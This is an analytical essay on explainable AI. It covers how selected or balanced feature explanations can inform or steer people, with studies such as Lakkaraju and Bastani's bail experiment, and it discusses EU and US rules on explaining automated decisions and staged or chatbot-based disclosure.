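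In August 2026, Yin, Miller and colleagues were still setting out a long-term research agenda in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. They propose basing evaluative AI on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasons as arguments which can support or attack one another. This would suit Schütze and colleagues' check for agreement. If a woman objected that the link between gender and risk came from outdated data, the system could record her objection as an attack on one argument and leave the other nine unchanged. It would then need to determine whether the objection was strong enough to defeat the argument, so she could not delete every reason she disliked.

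### Balance and false balance

A short or badly ordered explanation can look one-sided unless it includes both kinds of feature. If a guided explanation picked three of the man's features at random, there would be a 29% chance that all three favoured risk, and he might conclude that nothing in his answers pointed towards caution. Explanations can also strengthen confirmation bias. *Humans in XAI* cites an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to follow advice that agreed with their beliefs. Opposing features give such people something to weigh against their first impression, and several of the clinicians who tested a diagnostic program asked for this kind of information.

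Balancing the features does not require showing equal numbers of each. Under an equal-numbers rule, a man with nine risk-seeking answers and one risk-averse answer would see one of each, which would hide eight of his ten answers and make a clear case look evenly split. Journalists call this *false balance*, which means giving two positions equal attention when the evidence mostly favours one. For someone with ten risk-seeking answers, the system would have no risk-averse answer to show.

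Telling people the true split may not stop a balanced display from misleading them. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of various economic questions. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling questions on which the experts largely agreed from questions on which they were divided. If people treat features as they treat experts, a three-against-three display would mislead the man even with a line above it saying that his answers split 7 to 3. Showing all ten features, with the risk-averse ones spread evenly through the list, would avoid the conflict between the number and the examples.

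A simple count works here only because every answer changes the score by the same amount. The earlier model that recommended level 4.5 had three large risk-seeking features and seven small risk-averse ones. Their attributions added up to +3.7 and −4.2, a split of 47% to 53%. A display based on the count would make the case for caution look much stronger than the case for risk, when it was only slightly stronger.

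## Does a selected explanation inform people or steer them?

A designer who judges explanations by how many people follow the advice can test several selections of features and keep the most persuasive one. This would work just as well for bad advice as for good, and the designer wouldn't have to state anything false. For example, a broker who earns more from risky investments could show the woman with ten answers any three of her six risk-seeking features, all of them true.

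### Leaving out what people would object to

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, ran an early test of how far omissions can mislead people. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if a judge released them on bail. The students objected mainly to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from US court records with 37 features. It used race and gender, ignored the two features the students most wanted, and correctly predicted the outcomes for 83% of the defendants in a test set.

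The model was a readable list of if-then rules. The researchers made three explanations of it, each a different list of rules that gave nearly the same predictions. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail time and missed court dates | Same prediction as the model | Would deploy the model |
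|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two they wanted | Left out | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between students who saw race and gender and those who didn't is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001 on approximate counts). The gap between 70% and 88% is only one or two people, so it could easily be chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

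An explanation's *fidelity* is the share of cases in which it gives the same prediction as the model. High fidelity did not protect the students, because one feature can stand in for another. Suppose a model classifies everyone from one ethnic group as risky, and that everyone in the group lives in one postcode where nobody else lives. A rule that mentions only the postcode then matches the model in every case, although the model never uses postcodes. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still be misleading, by which they mean that it leads people to misjudge whether to trust the model. They treated the verdict of the students who saw the model itself as the correct one.

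The explanation that users trusted most omitted features and also named two that the model never used. A guided explanation like those in the lottery experiment names only features that affected the advice. The explanation with none of the four features is more similar to a guided explanation, though it also used other features as stand-ins for race and gender.

Leaving out a feature can mislead people even when the designer doesn't intend to. The usual rule of showing the largest attributions, and the coverage measure that goes with it, rank features by their effect on the output, but people may care about a feature for other reasons. If gender changed the woman's recommended level by only 0.1, it would never be among her top three features, yet she might reject the system if she knew it used gender at all.

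Lakkaraju and Bastani asked people whether they would approve a model, not whether they would follow its advice about a particular defendant. But omissions may also mislead people who are deciding whether to follow advice, since many assume the few features they see are the most important ones.

### Why designers have to select

The main defence of guided explanations is that people always explain things selectively. A doctor who explains a diagnosis names the two or three findings that decided it and leaves out the normal test results. Patients rarely feel deceived, because a list of every result would make the important ones harder to find.

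A full list also does little for people who can't interpret it. In the apartment experiments, people who could see all eight coefficients of a model predicted its output no better than people who saw none. A designer can even use a full list to hide a feature. The bail records have 37 features, and few readers would notice race on row 30 of a table that listed them all.

This is a good argument against treating completeness as a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't justify every selection. The doctor chooses findings because they settled the diagnosis, and the patient can ask about the rest. If she chose the same three findings because they made patients agree to surgery, she would be steering the patient, even though all three were true.

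One way to tell informing from steering is to compare people who see the selection with people who have understood the whole calculation. If both groups reach similar decisions, the selection has saved people effort without changing what they decide. In the bail study, the explanation that left out all four features raised approval from about 9% to 70%, which is a clear case of steering. In the lottery experiment, about as many people took the advice with three features as with all eleven, but this is evidence against steering only if the people shown all eleven understood the table.

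### What the law requires

European and American rules both allow short explanations, but they put different limits on what a company may leave out.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

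An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted it to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information.

The Court of Justice instead held that the woman could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. But the explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, however complex the calculation. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

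Three features out of ten would probably not meet this standard, because the person would not learn what other data the system had used. A list of the ten questions might meet it if it came with a sentence such as "Two more answers on the cautious side would have lowered your level from 6 to 4". The person would then know what the system had used without following the whole calculation.

Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it would not normally cover a system like Floka, which leaves the choice to the user. In 2026, the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that amendments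 to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

The EU's AI Act also covers some decisions that people make with the help of AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of Article 86, which applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those used in employment and education. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she has a right to an explanation from the organisation that made it. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right belongs to the person affected, such as a job applicant, not to the recruiter who reads the AI's advice. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

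Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). However, in June the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament adopted amendments that postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The provisions that set the new dates don't mention Article 86, so in December 2026 a rejected job applicant may have a right to an explanation that depends on a classification not yet in force.

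The US rules on refusing credit are more specific about length. Lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It sets no fixed number and cites no evidence for choosing four.

The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. These conditions would rule out the most persuasive explanation in the bail study, which named features the model did not use. But lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against someone. They may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", which leaves the applicant to guess whether the period was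 too short or too long.

Lenders can also choose between different methods of selecting reasons. They may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods can give very different results, as in this invented example of a refused applicant:

| Factor | Points below people who just passed | Points below all applicants |
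|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 8 | 9 |
| Length of residence | 7 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 6 | 7 |
| Income | 4 | 12 |
| Existing debts | 3 | 10 |

If the lender gives two reasons, it would name payment history and length of residence under one method, and income and existing debts under the other. If it gives four, the two lists would share three factors. A short list can therefore be accurate and lawful but still depend heavily on the choice of method, which the applicant never sees. The comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to apply again, because it shows where she fell short.

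### A short explanation first, and the rest on request

Designers could answer many of these objections by showing the user a few features first and letting her open the full list. The first screen would stay short, and she could still check what the designer had left out. This would also suit the European standard, because a company could give a short account of the decision and put the complete list of data one click away.

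Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, recommend this approach on the basis of two studies. In the first, users expected a system with more transparent, incremental feedback to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the feedback was distracting and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about how the system worked. The second study suggested that users may benefit from initially simplified feedback that hides possible errors and helps them develop such rules.

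People's preferences before they use a system may therefore be a poor guide to how much it should show them. But hiding errors at the start is risky if the user is about to act on the advice. Someone learning to use a music app can discover its faults later with little harm, but someone who gets one recommendation about her savings may decide before she reaches the screen that shows the fault. In that case, the first screen should include any serious doubt about the advice, even if this makes the system harder to learn.

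The stages can also follow the structure of the model instead of hiding part of a list. In *Incremental XAI* (2024), Bo and colleagues first give people a set of general factors that work for typical cases, then add a few adjustments for special cases. In symbols, the weight that a user applies to a feature is

weight = general weight + adjustment

where most adjustments are zero. Suppose the ten-question score treated everyone alike, except that good health counted for 1 point instead of 0.5 among people over 65. A 40-year-old would need only the general rule. A 70-year-old would need the same rule and one correction, which is easier to remember than a separate set of ten weights.

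Bo and colleagues found that people recalled and understood explanations built up in steps better than local ones, which cover one case at a time. They also found that the stepwise explanations gave people a general understanding as quickly as a single set of rules for the whole model. This supports the stepwise approach, but better recall and understanding do not necessarily lead to appropriate reliance.

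### Asking a chatbot for more

A chatbot also provides information on request, because users can ask about whatever puzzles them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a chatbot with other displays among 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person judged ten applicants, described by eleven features, before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

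One group saw only the AI's advice. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation under separate tabs, including SHAP attributions and the smallest change that would reverse the AI's answer. Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation from chatbots. One chatbot offered fixed options, another also directed people to the features they had named as most important to their own decision, and the last used a large language model to answer questions in free text.

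| What people could consult | Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Correct final decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the advice | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chatbot with fixed options | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot that used their own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
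| Language-model chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. Only the chatbot with fixed options made them significantly more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who used the language-model chatbot took the longest and were the worst at resisting wrong advice.

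Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the user. Compared with advice alone, the chatbot with fixed options raised the rate of helpful switches by 25 percentage points and lowered the rate of justified refusals to switch by 34. If these averages held for every disagreement, that chatbot would improve decisions only if the AI was right in more than 34 / (25 + 34), or 58%, of disagreements. For the language-model chatbot, the threshold would be 46 / (13 + 46), or 78%.

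He and colleagues report in their abstract that a conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard, but their test of that hypothesis found no significant difference. They also compared the three features that people named as most important with the SHAP ranking. People who used the language-model chatbot did significantly worse on this measure than the other groups with explanations. He and colleagues suggest that fluent answers may have made these people feel that they understood the system when they didn't. They also found that people who reported more understanding and trust tended to overrely more.

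The experiment used GPT-4 to explain the attributions, and newer models may explain them more accurately. Greater accuracy would not necessarily make people more critical of wrong advice, since a clearer explanation of a wrong prediction can also be more convincing. The experiment also had no group that read a short, fixed explanation, so it can't show whether people rely on the AI less appropriately when they explore explanations than when they only read one.

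### How many people open the next stage?

Disclosing information in stages corrects a misleading first screen only for people who continue past it, and there is little evidence about how many do. The study by He and colleagues required people using a chatbot to view at least two kinds of explanation for each applicant, so its results don't show how many would have looked by choice. In the earlier test of evaluative AI, people saw evidence only on request and made little use of it.

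The results of the bail study give a sense of how much this matters. Suppose a first screen leaves out race and gender, and 70% of the people who stop there would approve the model. Those who open the full rules approve it 9% of the time, as the students who saw the model did. The overall approval rate then depends on how many people open the rules:

| Share who open the full rules | Share who approve the model |
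|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 15% |

Even if half the users looked further, 40% would still approve a model that hardly any would accept if they knew how it worked. The true figure could be higher, because people who liked the first screen may read the rest less critically, or lower, if the people who look further are those most likely to object.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a version of this by letting the six law students who had not taken part in the main experiment explore different explanations of the model. Only one of the six then trusted it. This is encouraging, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval for the share who trusted it runs from below 1% to 64%. The students could also ask for a view of the model that separated defendants by race or gender. Law students are likely to think of asking for this when the subject is bail, but someone who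 receives advice about her savings may not know that her gender played a part.

A button marked "More details" does little to help the user because it gives her no reason to press it. She would learn what she was missing and why it might matter if the first screen read, "We also used seven other answers, including your gender and health, and together they lowered your recommended level." The designer would still choose what to show first, but the user could see that and decide whether to look at the rest.
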